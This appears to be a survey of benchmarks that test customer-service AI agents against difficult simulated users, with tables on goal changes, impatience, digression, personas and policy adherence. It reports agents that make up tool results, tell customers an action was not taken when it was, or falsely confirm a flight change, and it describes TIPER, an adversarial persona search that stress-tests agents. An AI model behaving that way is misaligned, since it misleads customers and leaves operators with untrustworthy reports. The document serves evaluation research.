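| τ² shop | 26.6% | 55.1% |
| τ² airline | 34.3% | 47.6% |

When Zhang, Chao and colleagues removed the goal changes and kept everything else the same, agents did better. The changes hurt agents with good questioning strategies less. Changes also used up more of the user's patience, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the new goal from that of the extra conversation it requires. The researchers found all four kinds of change in real sessions on a commercial agent platform, although they can't publish the data.

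Drift-Bench++ also tests directly whether agents are still following an outdated goal. When an agent fails after a goal change, a program checks whether its final answer would have been correct for the previous goal. When GPT-5.5 worked without asking questions, its answer fit the previous goal in 5.5% of these failures on WebShop, 32.8% on the airline tasks and 62.1% on the shop tasks.

The low WebShop figure probably understates the influence of old requirements. An answer counts as outdated only if it satisfies the old goal completely, so a product that matches some old and some new requirements doesn't count. The figures for the shop and airline tasks may be too high, because if an agent completed the old request before the user changed her mind, the result can still count as outdated even if the agent later tried to follow the new request and failed for another reason.

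### When the agent has already acted

Most of these tests provide little evidence about whether agents can undo an action. InterruptBench interrupts agents after they have started work, but the interruptions don't invalidate their progress. Drift-Bench++ allows no further changes on WebShop once the agent has bought something.

On the shop and airline tasks, Drift-Bench++ lets the user change her mind after the agent has altered a record. Because some actions are irreversible, Zhang, Chao and colleagues don't require the final database to match the correct one. The agent only has to complete the actions the new goal requires. Suppose the agent changes the delivery address on one order, and the customer then decides she wants a different order sent there instead. The agent can still pass if it updates the second order but leaves the first going to the wrong address.

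An evaluator could test this by having the simulated user make the same change of goal in two versions of a task, just before the agent alters a record in one and just after in the other. In the second version, the checker would have to require the agent to reverse its first action if the tools and policy allow it, and otherwise to tell the customer that it can't be reversed. The difference in success rates would show how much harder the change is to handle once the agent has acted.

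## Impatient, digressing and incoherent users

Some users give the agent every fact it needs and keep the same goal, but are still hard to deal with. They wander off the subject, lose their temper, send half a sentence or ask for things the agent cannot do. Shim and colleagues tested these four behaviours with NCUser, whose modules ensure that the simulated customer eventually conveys the whole goal. With the steered customers of τ-Trait, He and colleagues tested impatience, confusion, scepticism and incoherence.

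### NCUser's scores

Shim and colleagues ran five agents on 89 MultiWOZ tasks, each with several kinds of booking, and on 157 tasks from τ-bench. Every agent attempted each task four times with each type of customer. An attempt counted as failed if the agent had not finished within 30 steps, where a step is one tool call or one message to the customer. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | Benchmark | Cooperative | Digression | Incomplete messages | Impossible requests | Impatience |
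|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | MultiWOZ | 92.7 | 89.3 | 88.2 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| | τ-bench | 45.5 | 39.5 | 45.4 | 41.7 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | MultiWOZ | 77.8 | 57.3 | 69.9 | 62.4 | 69.4 |
| | τ-bench | 41.4 | 32.3 | 39.3 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | MultiWOZ | 62.6 | 49.4 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 47.5 |
| | τ-bench | 21.8 | 14.7 | 16.4 | 18.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | MultiWOZ | 48.3 | 27.2 | 26.1 | 47.2 | 41.0 |
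| | τ-bench | 27.9 | 20.4 | 30.1 | 26.6 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | MultiWOZ | 23.6 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 16.9 | 26.7 |
| | τ-bench | 12.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.8 |

Averaged over the ten rows, digression lowered success by 29.1% relative to the cooperative customer. Incomplete messages lowered it by about 18%, impossible requests by about 12% and impatience by about 11%. In percentage points, the average losses were 10.7, 6.7, 4.9 and 4.4, in the same order.

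Weak agents account for much of these averages. When customers digressed, GPT-4.1-nano lost 43% of its τ-bench score, but that was a drop of only 5.2 points, from 12.0% to 6.8%. GPT-4.1-mini lost slightly more points on the same tasks (45.5% to 39.5%), but this was only 13% of its score, and on MultiWOZ it fell only from 92.7% to 89.3%. Without GPT-4.1-nano, the average relative drop for digression is 24% instead of 29%. But digression can also hurt a fairly capable agent. Qwen3-235B solved 77.8% of the MultiWOZ tasks with cooperative customers and 57.3% with digressing ones.

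Each MultiWOZ score is based on 356 runs and each τ-bench score on 628, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Shim and colleagues also combined the MultiWOZ tasks with 143 simpler ones that involve a single kind of booking. On this larger set, GPT-4.1-nano no longer seemed to do better with impatient customers, as its success rate fell from 39.1% with cooperative customers to 37.1% with impatient ones. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate was 94.0% with cooperative customers, 90.1% with digressing ones and 89.2% with impatient ones, so impatience now did slightly more harm than digression. The ranking of the four behaviours is therefore an average over these agents and may not hold for the best one.

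### What the agents did wrong

When customers digressed, the extra errors agents made were mostly failures to act. Across the five agents, missed MultiWOZ bookings rose from 806 to 1,361, while bookings of the wrong hotel, restaurant or train fell from 248 to 182. On τ-bench, agents also left out required database changes more often. GPT-4.1-mini was an exception on MultiWOZ, where its extra errors were mainly wrong bookings.

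Impossible requests led some agents to look up the same documentation repeatedly. MultiWOZ agents have to retrieve each tool's instructions before using it, and GPT-4.1-mini's repeated lookups rose from 0.02 to 0.57 per conversation. Shim and colleagues see these repeated lookups as a main cause of the lower scores because they use up steps. But GPT-4.1-mini lost only 3.4 points, while Qwen3-235B hardly repeated any lookups and lost 15.4. Qwen3-235B instead made up the results of tool calls 1.13 times per conversation, up from 0.33 with a cooperative customer.

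In one of the printed conversations, the customer wants a restaurant table for seven and asks for a private dining room. The agent has no tool to check this but promises to find out. The customer then asks about ordering Beef Wellington in advance, and the agent promises to check that as well. It repeatedly asks him to hold on, and the conversation ends without a booking number. If the agent had admitted at the start that it could not check either request, it could have booked the table.

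Incomplete messages hurt performance more on MultiWOZ, where the average relative loss was 24%, than on τ-bench, where it was 11%. On MultiWOZ, agents often called tools with parameter names that don't exist. Qwen3-30B did this 6.44 times per conversation, up from 4.78, and GPT-4.1-mini 1.05 times, up from 0.52. Digression also increased these errors. They almost never happened on τ-bench, where the agent's prompt contains the full documentation. Including the documentation may therefore protect an agent from confusing messages, although the two benchmarks differ in other ways.

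All five agents apologised much more when customers were impatient. On MultiWOZ, the share of messages containing an apology rose from 1% to 14% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 16% to 35% for Llama 3.1 70B. Shim and colleagues suggest that the apologies use up steps and make the customer angrier. This explanation fits Llama's large drop in performance on MultiWOZ, but GPT-4.1-nano apologised just as often there and its performance did not drop.

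The customer's outbursts may waste more time than the apologies. In another conversation, the agent can't find a cheap Welsh restaurant, so it offers three Chinese ones and asks which to book. The customer sends five angry messages, one threatening legal action, before he picks one of the three. The simulator generates these outbursts from a prompt to express frustration "Regardless of the context of this conversation", so the messages need not answer the agent's question. The agent can do little until he chooses.

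### How much harm comes from the test's own rules

The agent must reply to every message from the customer, and each reply uses one of its 30 steps. So a talkative customer can make the agent fail even if the agent never makes a mistake. The table shows how often this may have happened on MultiWOZ.

| Agent | Runs that failed at the limit, cooperative customer | Runs that failed at the limit, digressing customer | Total loss of success from digression |
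|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1% | 3% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 5% | 9% | 20.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 38% | 13.2 points |
| Qwen3-30B | 20% | 35% | 21.1 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 15% | 44% | 13.8 points |

Few of Qwen3-235B's runs reached the limit, so the limit explains little of the drop in its success rate. It could explain much of the drop for the three weaker agents, although many of their runs that reached the limit would probably have failed anyway. For example, GPT-4.1-nano's failures at the limit rose by twice as much as its success rate fell.

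Shim and colleagues tested this by raising the limit to 50 steps for two of the weak agents. Qwen3-30B's loss from digression shrank from 21.1 to 13.2 points, and its loss from incomplete messages shrank from 22.2 to 13.5. For GPT-4.1-nano, the same losses shrank from 13.8 to 9.9 points and from 8.9 to 5.9, respectively. These four reductions range from 28% to 39%, although the researchers conclude that the losses stay at a comparable level. The step limit thus seems to cause about a third of the harm to weak agents, with the users' behaviour causing the rest.

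The customer's complaints about ignored remarks also make the digression test harder, because a complaint sometimes replaces the answer the agent needs. In one conversation, the agent asks whether to book a hotel under a particular ID. The customer replies only that his question about golf evidently wasn't important enough, so the agent has to ask for confirmation again.

The complaint was also unfair. The customer had asked about the highest score in golf history, and the agent had answered that it had no access to golf records. The module that detects ignored remarks should have accepted this answer, since under its instructions any acknowledgement of the topic is enough. So some of the measured harm may come from complaints about remarks the agent did not ignore.

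GPT-4.1-nano lost the largest share of its success rate to digression and also received the most complaints. An evaluator could measure the effect of the complaints by rerunning the same tasks with digressions but no complaints. The closest evidence comes from an extra experiment on MINT, a set of question-answering, mathematics and programming tests in which the simulated user comments on the agent's work. Shim and colleagues removed the complaints there because the agent does not reply to the user. Digression lowered the success of three agents by an average of 6%, compared with 32% for the same agents in the main experiment. On ColBench, a programming test for which the researchers changed only the modules for impatience and impossible requests, the figure was 15%. These results are consistent with complaints causing much of the loss, but MINT differs too much from a customer-service conversation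 to confirm it.

### Two behaviours at once

GPT-4.1-mini coped well with each behaviour alone but much less well with pairs. If two behaviours did not affect each other, the loss from the pair would roughly equal the sum of their separate losses. The table compares that sum with the measured loss, in percentage points.

| Pair of behaviours | MultiWOZ, sum | MultiWOZ, measured | τ-bench, sum | τ-bench, measured |
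|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digression and incomplete messages | 7.9 | 16.6 | 6.1 | 10.9 |
| Incomplete messages and impossible requests | 7.9 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Incomplete messages and impatience | 6.5 | 12.6 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Impatience and impossible requests | 5.4 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Impatience and digression | 5.4 | 9.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| Digression and impossible requests | 6.8 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

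On MultiWOZ, five of the six pairs of behaviours reduced the agent's performance about twice as much as their separate losses would suggest. On τ-bench, incomplete messages and impatience each had almost no effect alone, but together they cost 7.4 points. Testing one behaviour at a time could therefore overestimate how well an agent copes with a customer who is both angry and hard to understand. However, the separate losses are small enough to be partly due to chance, and Shim and colleagues tested pairs with only this one agent, so the doubling may not hold for others.

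### τ-Trait's scores

He and colleagues tested four agents on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks and on 35 new tasks for a telecom company and a telehealth service, where patients book video appointments. The table shows how much each trait changed each agent's success rate relative to its score without the trait, averaged over three runs of each task.

| Domain | Agent | Impatience | Confusion | Scepticism | Incoherence |
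|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GLM-4.5 | −12.8% | −16.9% | −11.0% | −12.2% |
| | GPT-4o | −4.4% | −5.0% | −6.7% | −6.7% |
| | Kimi K2 | −6.2% | −9.5% | −11.8% | −7.1% |
| | GPT-5 | −22.5% | −19.2% | −22.5% | −17.5% |
| Shop | GLM-4.5 | −2.6% | −5.4% | +0.2% | −0.5% |
| | GPT-4o | −25.9% | −34.2% | −29.2% | −22.9% |
| | Kimi K2 | −31.2% | −45.7% | −21.9% | −21.4% |
| | GPT-5 | −62.6% | −44.1% | −23.3% | −28.3% |
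| Telecom and telehealth | GLM-4.5 | −3.9% | −16.8% | +0.8% | −2.3% |
| | GPT-4o | −16.9% | −14.0% | −11.5% | −8.7% |
| | Kimi K2 | −14.7% | −18.1% | −11.4% | −4.5% |
| | GPT-5 | −11.5% | −30.0% | −24.5% | −13.5% |

Confusion did the most harm on average (22%), followed by impatience (18%), scepticism (14%) and incoherence (12%). The differences between agents were larger than the differences between these traits. GPT-5 lost an average of 27% across the three domains, while GLM-4.5 lost 7%. The shop was the hardest setting for every agent except GLM-4.5, which lost least there.

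The study's summary figures are lower than some of these results. The abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 gives an average drop of 4–20%, replacing the first version's 2–30%. In the table, the average drop for each agent in each domain ranges from 2.1% to 39.6%. The main text gives a maximum drop of 46%, but GPT-5's drop with impatient shop customers was 62.6%.

It's hard to judge how much of each drop the trait caused. The table gives only percentage changes, without the underlying scores or the name of the model that played the customer without the trait. The choice of that model can affect scores even when no trait is added. GPT-4o solved 60.4% of the shop tasks when GPT-4o played an ordinary customer and 55.0% when an unsteered Llama 3.1 8B did, a relative drop of 9%. The 35 telecom and telehealth tasks are also too few to measure small changes. The simulated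 customers probably caused some of the failures, since the audit by Xie and colleagues found task-critical errors in 28% of τ-Trait conversations.

Two of the printed conversations show how agent and customer can both contribute to a bad result. In the first, a customer wants to move his business-class flights to economy. Kimi K2 succeeds with the default version of this customer. The sceptical version asks why he should bother giving details and gives his user ID grudgingly. Kimi K2 then updates a reservation with the cabin set to "business", the class he already had, and tells him that it has changed the flight to economy. He et al. blame such failures on agents that don't persist in asking for information, but this one seems to be an error in a tool call.

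The second conversation is about a telehealth appointment. The customer asks for a particular Tuesday, and the agent says the time is free. She tells it to schedule an appointment but adds that she is unclear about the details. The agent then claims, without checking, that the date has passed, and offers other times. The customer asks for a step-by-step plan and ends the conversation without choosing a time. The agent contradicts itself, but it could not have booked any of the other times because its policy requires an explicit yes from the customer.

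Traits lowered scores much more in a separate test with the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. He et al. had a steered model rewrite the requests in 200 multi-turn tasks. GPT-4o's score fell by 56% on average and Kimi K2's by 66%. Impatience had the smallest effect on both agents, lowering GPT-4o's score by 41% and Kimi K2's by 48%. Because the requests were rewritten in advance, the customer could not correct the agent's misunderstandings. If a rewrite lost a detail, that would also count against the agent.

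### Why the two studies differ on impatience

Impatience was the least harmful of four user behaviors in NCUser and the second most harmful of four in τ-Trait, but the two papers compared it with different behaviors. The average drops are closer than the rankings suggest. Impatient customers lowered success by 13% on τ-bench tasks in NCUser, and by 21% on the airline and shop tasks in τ-Trait, or 14% without GPT-5. The papers differ mainly on the better agents. In NCUser, GPT-4.1-mini had the highest scores and lost only about 1% on τ-bench. In τ-Trait, GPT-5 lost 22.5% on airline tasks and 62.6% on shop tasks.

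The agents may differ, and the impatience differs too. NCUser's customer gets angry only after a refusal or a delay, and he still conveys all the facts. τ-Trait's customer is impatient from the first message, and steering affects everything he writes, including which facts he gives, so he may also withhold information, which is harmful on its own.

In τ-bench, an agent can transfer the customer to a human colleague, which is the right outcome in only a few tasks. For NCUser, Shim and colleagues removed this option and the eight tasks that require it, because agents had used it too often in an earlier trial. In that trial, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 of 240 conversations with cooperative customers, 58 when customers made impossible requests and 87 when they were impatient. With impatient customers, transfers rose from 16 to 54 for GLM-4.5 and from 27 to 75 for DeepSeek V3.1. Impatience might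 well have harmed GPT-4.1-mini's performance much more if NCUser had kept the option. The telehealth policy in τ-Trait does allow transfers, so some agents tested there may have given up by transferring the customer.

*ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of customer support for online shops, separates an angry tone from impatience. It ran a GPT-4o agent with all eight combinations of calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague customers. On average, anger lowered the success rate by 2.5 points, impatience by 5.9 and vagueness by 8.3. So a calm but impatient customer seems harder for an agent than an angry but patient one. The results come from only 20 tasks, chosen because the customer's persona made a difference, so the effects would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of tasks.

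Combining traits in *ECom-Bench* did not multiply the harm as it did in NCUser. A customer who was angry, impatient and vague lowered success from 58.3% to 40.0%, a loss of 18.3 points, while the losses from the three traits separately add up to 26.8. This may be because vagueness and impatience can make the same tasks fail, so adding the separate losses counts those tasks twice.

A switch between patient and impatient also leaves out the customers in between. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives each simulated user a score from 0 to 1 for every personality trait, including optional ones such as patience. It draws the scores from a normal distribution, t ~ N(μ, σ²), then raises any score below 0 to 0 and lowers any score above 1 to 1. The evaluator chooses the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, so they can create hundreds of customers who are mostly impatient, but to different degrees.

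NCUser, τ-Trait and ECom-Bench all tested agents that are now old. The newest is GPT-5, from August 2025, and most are much weaker than the models companies use today. NCUser's average loss of 29.1% from digression is therefore a poor guide to how current agents would do, especially since its best agent lost less than half as much on either benchmark. Researchers have since tested newer agents with NCUser's user behaviours.

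## Whether agents keep to their rules with difficult users

Success and policy adherence need separate measures because an agent can please a customer by breaking the operator's rules, or follow every rule and still get the task wrong. In Yusuf Rossi's exchange of a keyboard and a thermostat, for example, the agent could complete the exchange correctly or not, and could keep or break the rules in either case.

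| | Agent follows the policy | Agent breaks the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Database ends in the required state | Lists both items, checks that the list is complete, gets a yes and exchanges both in one call | Exchanges both items in one call without asking for a yes |
| Database ends in the wrong state | Follows every step but lists the wrong thermostat, which Rossi approves without checking | Exchanges the keyboard without checking that the list is complete, as GPT-4o did |

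τ-bench's database check passes both runs in the top row. It does catch a violation when the rule is about the result itself. If an agent grants a refund that the policy forbids, the customer is happy but the database is wrong. The check mainly misses breaches of procedure, such as leaving out a required notice.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that file the same dispute over an unauthorised payment. Only one tells the customer that he must also confirm the dispute in writing, a notice that US rules require in such a case. Across seven models and 120 tasks in regulated customer service, 69.3% of 840 runs reached the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the procedure. A run failed if it missed a single requirement, however minor.

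In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) rescored τ-bench runs with six extra checks of the agent's conduct. GPT-5's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral Large 3's fell from 68% to 16%. Some checks concern false statements or unanswered questions, so not every failure was a broken rule. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B reached the goal but failed a process or protection requirement in only 14 of 150 runs. The rate of such failures evidently depends on what the evaluator checks, so it can't be compared across benchmarks.

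### Customers who are in a hurry or ask for an exception

The customers in those tests were mostly ordinary. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, added pressure in a simulated bank. The tests used 156 cases, four open-weight models and five versions of the software around each model. He counted violations, where the agent did something forbidden, separately from over-refusals, where it failed to do something required. Without the second count, an agent that refused every request would look perfectly compliant.

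In one case, a customer wants to withdraw from a loan he signed 15 days ago, although the limit is 14 days. Whatever the agent replies, he then asks for an exception because he is only just over the limit. In half of the runs, he also says that he is in a hurry and will move his accounts, and the agent is told in its instructions that the bank evaluates it on customer satisfaction and sales. Across all cases, the violation rate was 9.7% with added pressure and 8.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

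The customer asked for an exception both with and without the added pressure, so the experiment can't show how much his persistence mattered. The most common violation was letting a customer withdraw from a loan when the rules didn't allow it (154 runs). Huyut attributes such failures mainly to models miscounting days, which seems to have caused more violations than the customer's threat to leave.

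In 26% of the violations, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. An evaluator who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Tests of rule adherence therefore need to check the log of tool calls.

### Customers who leave early or keep asking questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, tested 20 models on 132 customer-service cases with written policies. In 71 cases the agent must approve or refuse a request, and in 34 it must pass the case to a manager. In 12 the customer misremembers a fact, and in 10 the agent must first verify the customer's identity. In the last five, the right action depends on whether the customer keeps insisting.

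Each agent handled every case once with each of eight personas and three times with a neutral customer, for a total of 1,452 conversations. The persona conversations reused the agent's first reply to the neutral customer, so they differed only from that point on.

A case counts as complete only if the agent makes the right decision, looks up the required records first, carries out the decision with the right tools and ends the conversation as the policy requires. The policy requires the agent to close some cases and hand others to a manager. The completion rate therefore combines success and adherence to the policy in one score.

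In a pilot with one agent, the customer's behaviour changed the outcome only where the policy let the agent hand the conversation to a manager. This suggests that customers have little influence when a rule leaves the agent no alternative, and more when it can hand over an awkward conversation, though a single agent is weak evidence for this. Deng and colleagues chose their cases based on this pattern. They also kept personas that had changed the completion rate or whose main needs agents had often failed to meet. The results therefore probably overstate how much these personas would matter in customer service generally.

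The table shows averages for the 14 agents that Deng and colleagues tested with the same simulator and judges. GPT-6 Luna played the customer. A clear drop means that the 95% confidence interval for the change lies entirely below zero.

| Customer | Cases completed | Change from neutral | Agents with a clear drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 72.5% | – | – |
| Wants the reason for the outcome | 65.1% | −7.5 points | 7 of 14 |
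| Gives up early | 65.3% | −7.2 | 7 |
| Asks several questions at once | 67.9% | −4.6 | 4 |
| Worries about side effects | 68.8% | −3.8 | 2 |
| Wants to hear the options | 70.8% | −1.8 | 1 |
| Wants exact amounts and dates | 71.8% | −0.7 | 2 |
| Gets frustrated by a refusal | 72.1% | −0.5 | 1 |
| Doubts what he remembers | 73.2% | +0.7 | 0 |

Clear drops appeared in 24 of the 112 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about three. Polite requests for reasons did the most harm, and frustration did almost none.

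The customer's persona rarely changed the agent's decision. Agents decided wrongly in 8.3% of conversations with neutral customers and in 7.7% to 11.5% of the others, depending on the persona. The personas had more effect on how conversations ended. A wrong ending was the sole cause of failure in only 1.3% of neutral conversations, compared with 9.0% when the customer wanted reasons and 7.7% when the customer gave up early.

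The customer who gives up early says "never mind" as soon as the agent refuses. If the policy requires a handover, the agent still has to take a callback number and notify the manager, but it may not get the chance. With this customer, completion fell from 71.6% to 47.7% in the 34 cases that require a handover. An early exit doesn't always make the task impossible, but some of these failures may be unavoidable once the customer has gone.

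The customer who wants reasons causes the opposite problem, in which agents hand over cases they should close. In one case, the agent correctly restores a service that the company had removed by mistake, and the customer asks why it was removed. The record says only that the removal was an error. Of the 20 models, 17 handed the customer to a manager, although the policy required them to close the case. Across approved cases where a handover to a manager was possible, agents wrongly made one in 31.2% of conversations with this customer, compared with 3.8% with the neutral one.

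Some of the strongest agents lost the most, as this selection shows. The last three columns give the change, in percentage points, from each agent's result with the neutral customer.

| Agent | Completed, neutral customer | Gives up early | Wants the reason | Several questions at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.5% | −9.3 | −1.0 | −7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | −12.4 | −12.4 | −13.9 |
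| Fable 5.1 | 91.2% | −10.9 | −11.6 | −5.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.9% | −12.1 | −15.9 | −14.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.2% | −3.8 | +1.5 | −3.8 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 35.1% | −0.3 | −4.8 | +2.8 |

The averages cover 14 agents and exclude GPT-6 Astra, because Deng and colleagues had its scores but not its transcripts. Each change is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Weak agents may also look steadier than they are, because an agent that has already failed a case by skipping a look-up can't fail it again by ending the conversation wrongly.

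Skipped and late look-ups were the largest source of failure for most agents, whoever the customer was. They also explain some poor results with customers who misremember a fact. GLM 5.3 Flash completed only 21.2% of those cases, although it made the right decision in 32 of 36 neutral conversations. It didn't accept the customer's mistake, but it broke the policy by refusing as soon as the record contradicted him, before recording his membership level.

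Agents also sometimes completed a case without dealing with the customer's concern. Among the persona conversations that Deng and colleagues could score on both measures, agents completed the case in 6,632, but in 2,720 of those (41%) they left the customer's main need unmet. In another 1,407 conversations, they met the need but failed the case. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring either success or adherence.

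### Hurried users and skipped questions

Threats and hurry rarely made agents break the bank's prohibitions, but hurry seems to have more effect when the rule is to ask questions. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HoosierHelp*, tested seven models as agents that help people in Indiana find social services in a database of 3,971 real ones. Before searching, the agent must ask when the user is available, how he wants to make contact, which documents he has and whether he meets any eligibility conditions, unless he has already said. The impatient user complains about the questions but answers them.

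In one conversation, the user needs housing help in Brazil, Indiana. When GPT-4.1-mini asks where he is, he tells it and adds, "I don't have time for all these questions." The agent immediately searches for services open on Monday at noon in a particular county, although he hasn't mentioned a time or a county. It also never learns that he has photo identification. The search leads to the wrong service. Leaving the time and county blank would have been better, because the tool treats a blank field as no restriction.

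Li and colleagues report how often the agent's search exactly matched the user's requirements and how often the agent recommended the right service. The table shows their results averaged across the seven agents, with 48 conversations per agent for each behaviour.

| User behaviour | Search fields all correct | Right service recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 55.4% | 75.0% |
| Impatient | 41.7% | 72.6% |
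| Rambling | 30.4% | 57.7% |
| Asks for something the agent cannot do | 25.0% | 61.9% |
| Contradicts himself | 8.6% | 25.9% |

Impatient users lowered the accuracy of agents' searches by 13.7 points but the success rate of their recommendations by only 2.4, so an evaluator who checked only the recommendations would conclude that impatience did almost no harm. In the extreme case of Qwen3.6-27B, the share of correct searches fell from 64.6% to 33.3% with impatient users, while the share of correct recommendations rose from 72.9% to 77.1%. Its conversations shortened from 5.9 turns to 3.7, which suggests that it skipped questions.

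The search score is only an indirect measure of whether an agent asked its required questions. An agent can ask them all and still fill in a field wrongly, or skip one without hurting its score because the user happens to have no restriction. Li and colleagues could measure this directly by counting how many of the required questions the agent asked in each conversation.

The user who contradicts himself might say that Thursday morning suits him and also that he can't do Thursday morning, but he gives the real answer if the agent asks again. The very low scores suggest that agents rarely resolve the contradiction, though the test's limit of eight turns may also have lowered the scores. Six of the seven agents averaged more than seven turns with this user. The seventh, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged about four and recommended the right service most often, in 50% of cases.

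### Personas written to be easy or hard

A PayPal study, *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026), reports large differences between personas in both success and adherence. It describes each simulated user with 23 attributes: six demographic attributes, such as age and language ability; twelve traits, such as patience and assertiveness; and five emotions, such as frustration.

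As in *AgentWorld*, the program draws a score from 0 to 1 for each trait. Here, the scores are centred on the value in a handwritten profile, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The program then turns each score into an instruction for a low (below 0.35), medium or high (0.70 and above) level of the trait. For example, if a profile sets patience at 0.30 and the program draws 0.37, the user gets the instruction for medium patience. Emotions also depend on the situation. A dispute over a charge, for instance, raises frustration by 0.25.

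Agents' compliance with the procedure for making a booking was 63–68% with the easier user profiles and 45–52% with the harder ones. The largest gap was about 23 points, although the paper's abstract gives 15–20. In a separate set of 49,331 conversations, agents achieved the goal in 51.2% of those with the budget-conscious profile and 67.0% of those with the easiest one, a gap of 15.8 points. Because the two results come from different sets of tasks, they don't show that the type of user affects compliance more than it affects success.

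The spread doesn't show how real customers would fare, either. The conversations are synthetic, and Khedar and colleagues designed the user profiles to differ. The easier users know the subject, state their request clearly and accept suggestions, while the harder ones are unclear or make mistakes. A language model judged the results, and no human checked whether the users were realistic. Khedar and colleagues say the gaps match what they see in production, but they report no production data.

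The wording of the opening request mattered about as much as the persona. For the three profiles with published figures, changing a short, direct request to a vague one lowered goal achievement by 17 to 25 points.

Compliance can also change when a different model plays the customer. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) measured how often agents changed a record before verifying the customer's identity. With a different simulator, this rate fell from 32.0% to 10.4% for a Qwen agent but rose from 34.7% to 41.7% for a Haiku agent. A customer who volunteers their details early gives the agent less opportunity to break the rule.

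## Finding which behaviours harm a given agent most

In the tests so far, researchers chose the difficult behaviours in advance. A fixed list makes agents easy to compare, because they all meet the same kinds of customer. But it can miss whatever a particular agent handles worst, especially if the agent is newer and copes well with everything on the list. TIPER, the method by Xie and colleagues mentioned earlier, instead searches for the persona that makes a given agent fail most often.

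### How TIPER searches

TIPER looks for the persona p that causes the largest average drop in the agent's score:

R(p) = (1/N) × Σ [J_i(p₀) − J_i(p)], subject to ρ(p) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here p₀ is the default user, N is the number of tasks and J_i is the agent's expected score on task i in valid runs. The integrity rate ρ(p) is the share of runs in which the simulated user keeps to the assigned goal and facts, and ε is the largest share of invalid runs the evaluator will tolerate.

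Nobody can calculate these quantities from a persona's text, so TIPER estimates them by running conversations. It splits each domain's tasks into three groups. In the telecom domain, for example, it uses 30 tasks to invent personas, 30 to rank them and 54 for the final test. Each round of the search has six steps:

1. **Run the current persona.** TIPER tests the agent on ten of the search tasks, twice each. In the first round, the persona is the default user.
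2. **Propose a new one.** GPT-5.5 reads the conversations, suggests three weaknesses that a different behaviour might expose, picks one and rewrites about half of the persona.
3. **Check the text.** A smaller model rejects a persona that sounds unnatural, refuses to give known facts when asked directly or mentions details of a particular task. A separate filter rejects near-copies of earlier proposals.
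4. **Compare it with the old one.** The new persona must lower the agent's score on the same ten tasks.
5. **Check integrity.** TIPER runs the persona on the ranking tasks, and language models judge the failed runs. If more than 5% of these contain a serious mistake by the simulated user, TIPER rejects the persona.
6. **Select.** TIPER keeps up to three personas for the next round.

If a persona fails a check, GPT-5.5 learns why and can try again, up to eight times per round. The search lasts 15 rounds.

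The integrity check is strict when the agent rarely fails, because one invalid failure rejects a persona unless the agent failed in at least 20 of the 60 ranking runs. But TIPER examines only failed runs at this stage, so passing the check doesn't guarantee that the persona meets the formal condition on ρ(p). The search also ignores runs that reach the limit of 100 steps, so a persona can't rank highly just by using up the agent's steps, which may be how some of NCUser's digressing customers caused failures.

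The selection step uses Pareto selection, which compares personas task by task. Suppose an agent fails only the first of three tasks with persona A, only the second with persona B, and none with persona C. TIPER drops C, because A is at least as hard on every task and harder on one. It keeps both A and B, because each leads to a failure that the other doesn't. If more than three personas remain, TIPER keeps the three with which the agent scores lowest on average.

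After the last round, TIPER picks the persona with the lowest average score on the ranking tasks and runs it three times on each test task. The search never uses the test tasks, so a low score on them means the behaviour also harms the agent on new tasks from the same domain.

### How much the searched personas lower scores

GPT-5.4 scored lower with the searched persona in all 12 settings. Four come from τ³-bench, three from the piece-by-piece tasks of Laban and colleagues, one from the programming test ColBench, and four from VitaBench, a set of everyday service tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. The last column gives the 95% interval for the drop, in percentage points.

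| Setting | Default user | Searched persona | Drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 81.5% | 56.2% | 25.3 | 12.3 to 38.9 |
| Banking | 33.3% | 27.5% | 5.8 | −8.2 to 19.9 |
| Shop | 78.4% | 71.6% | 6.8 | −5.6 to 19.8 |
| Airline | 86.7% | 76.7% | 10.0 | −7.2 to 27.8 |
| Mathematics | 89.9% | 56.2% | 33.7 | 21.1 to 46.1 |
| Database queries | 65.2% | 50.4% | 14.8 | 4.3 to 25.5 |
| Tool calls | 52.6% | 40.0% | 12.6 | 5.2 to 20.7 |
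| Programming | 44.6% | 27.2% | 17.4 | 7.0 to 28.6 |
| Delivery | 66.7% | 41.7% | 25.0 | 15.0 to 35.0 |
| In-store services | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10.0 | 0.0 to 20.8 |
| Travel bookings | 51.7% | 34.2% | 17.5 | 6.7 to 28.3 |
| Mixed services | 54.2% | 34.2% | 20.0 | 6.7 to 32.5 |

Broken tasks are unlikely to explain these drops, given the human audit described earlier, although it covered only five of the 12 settings.

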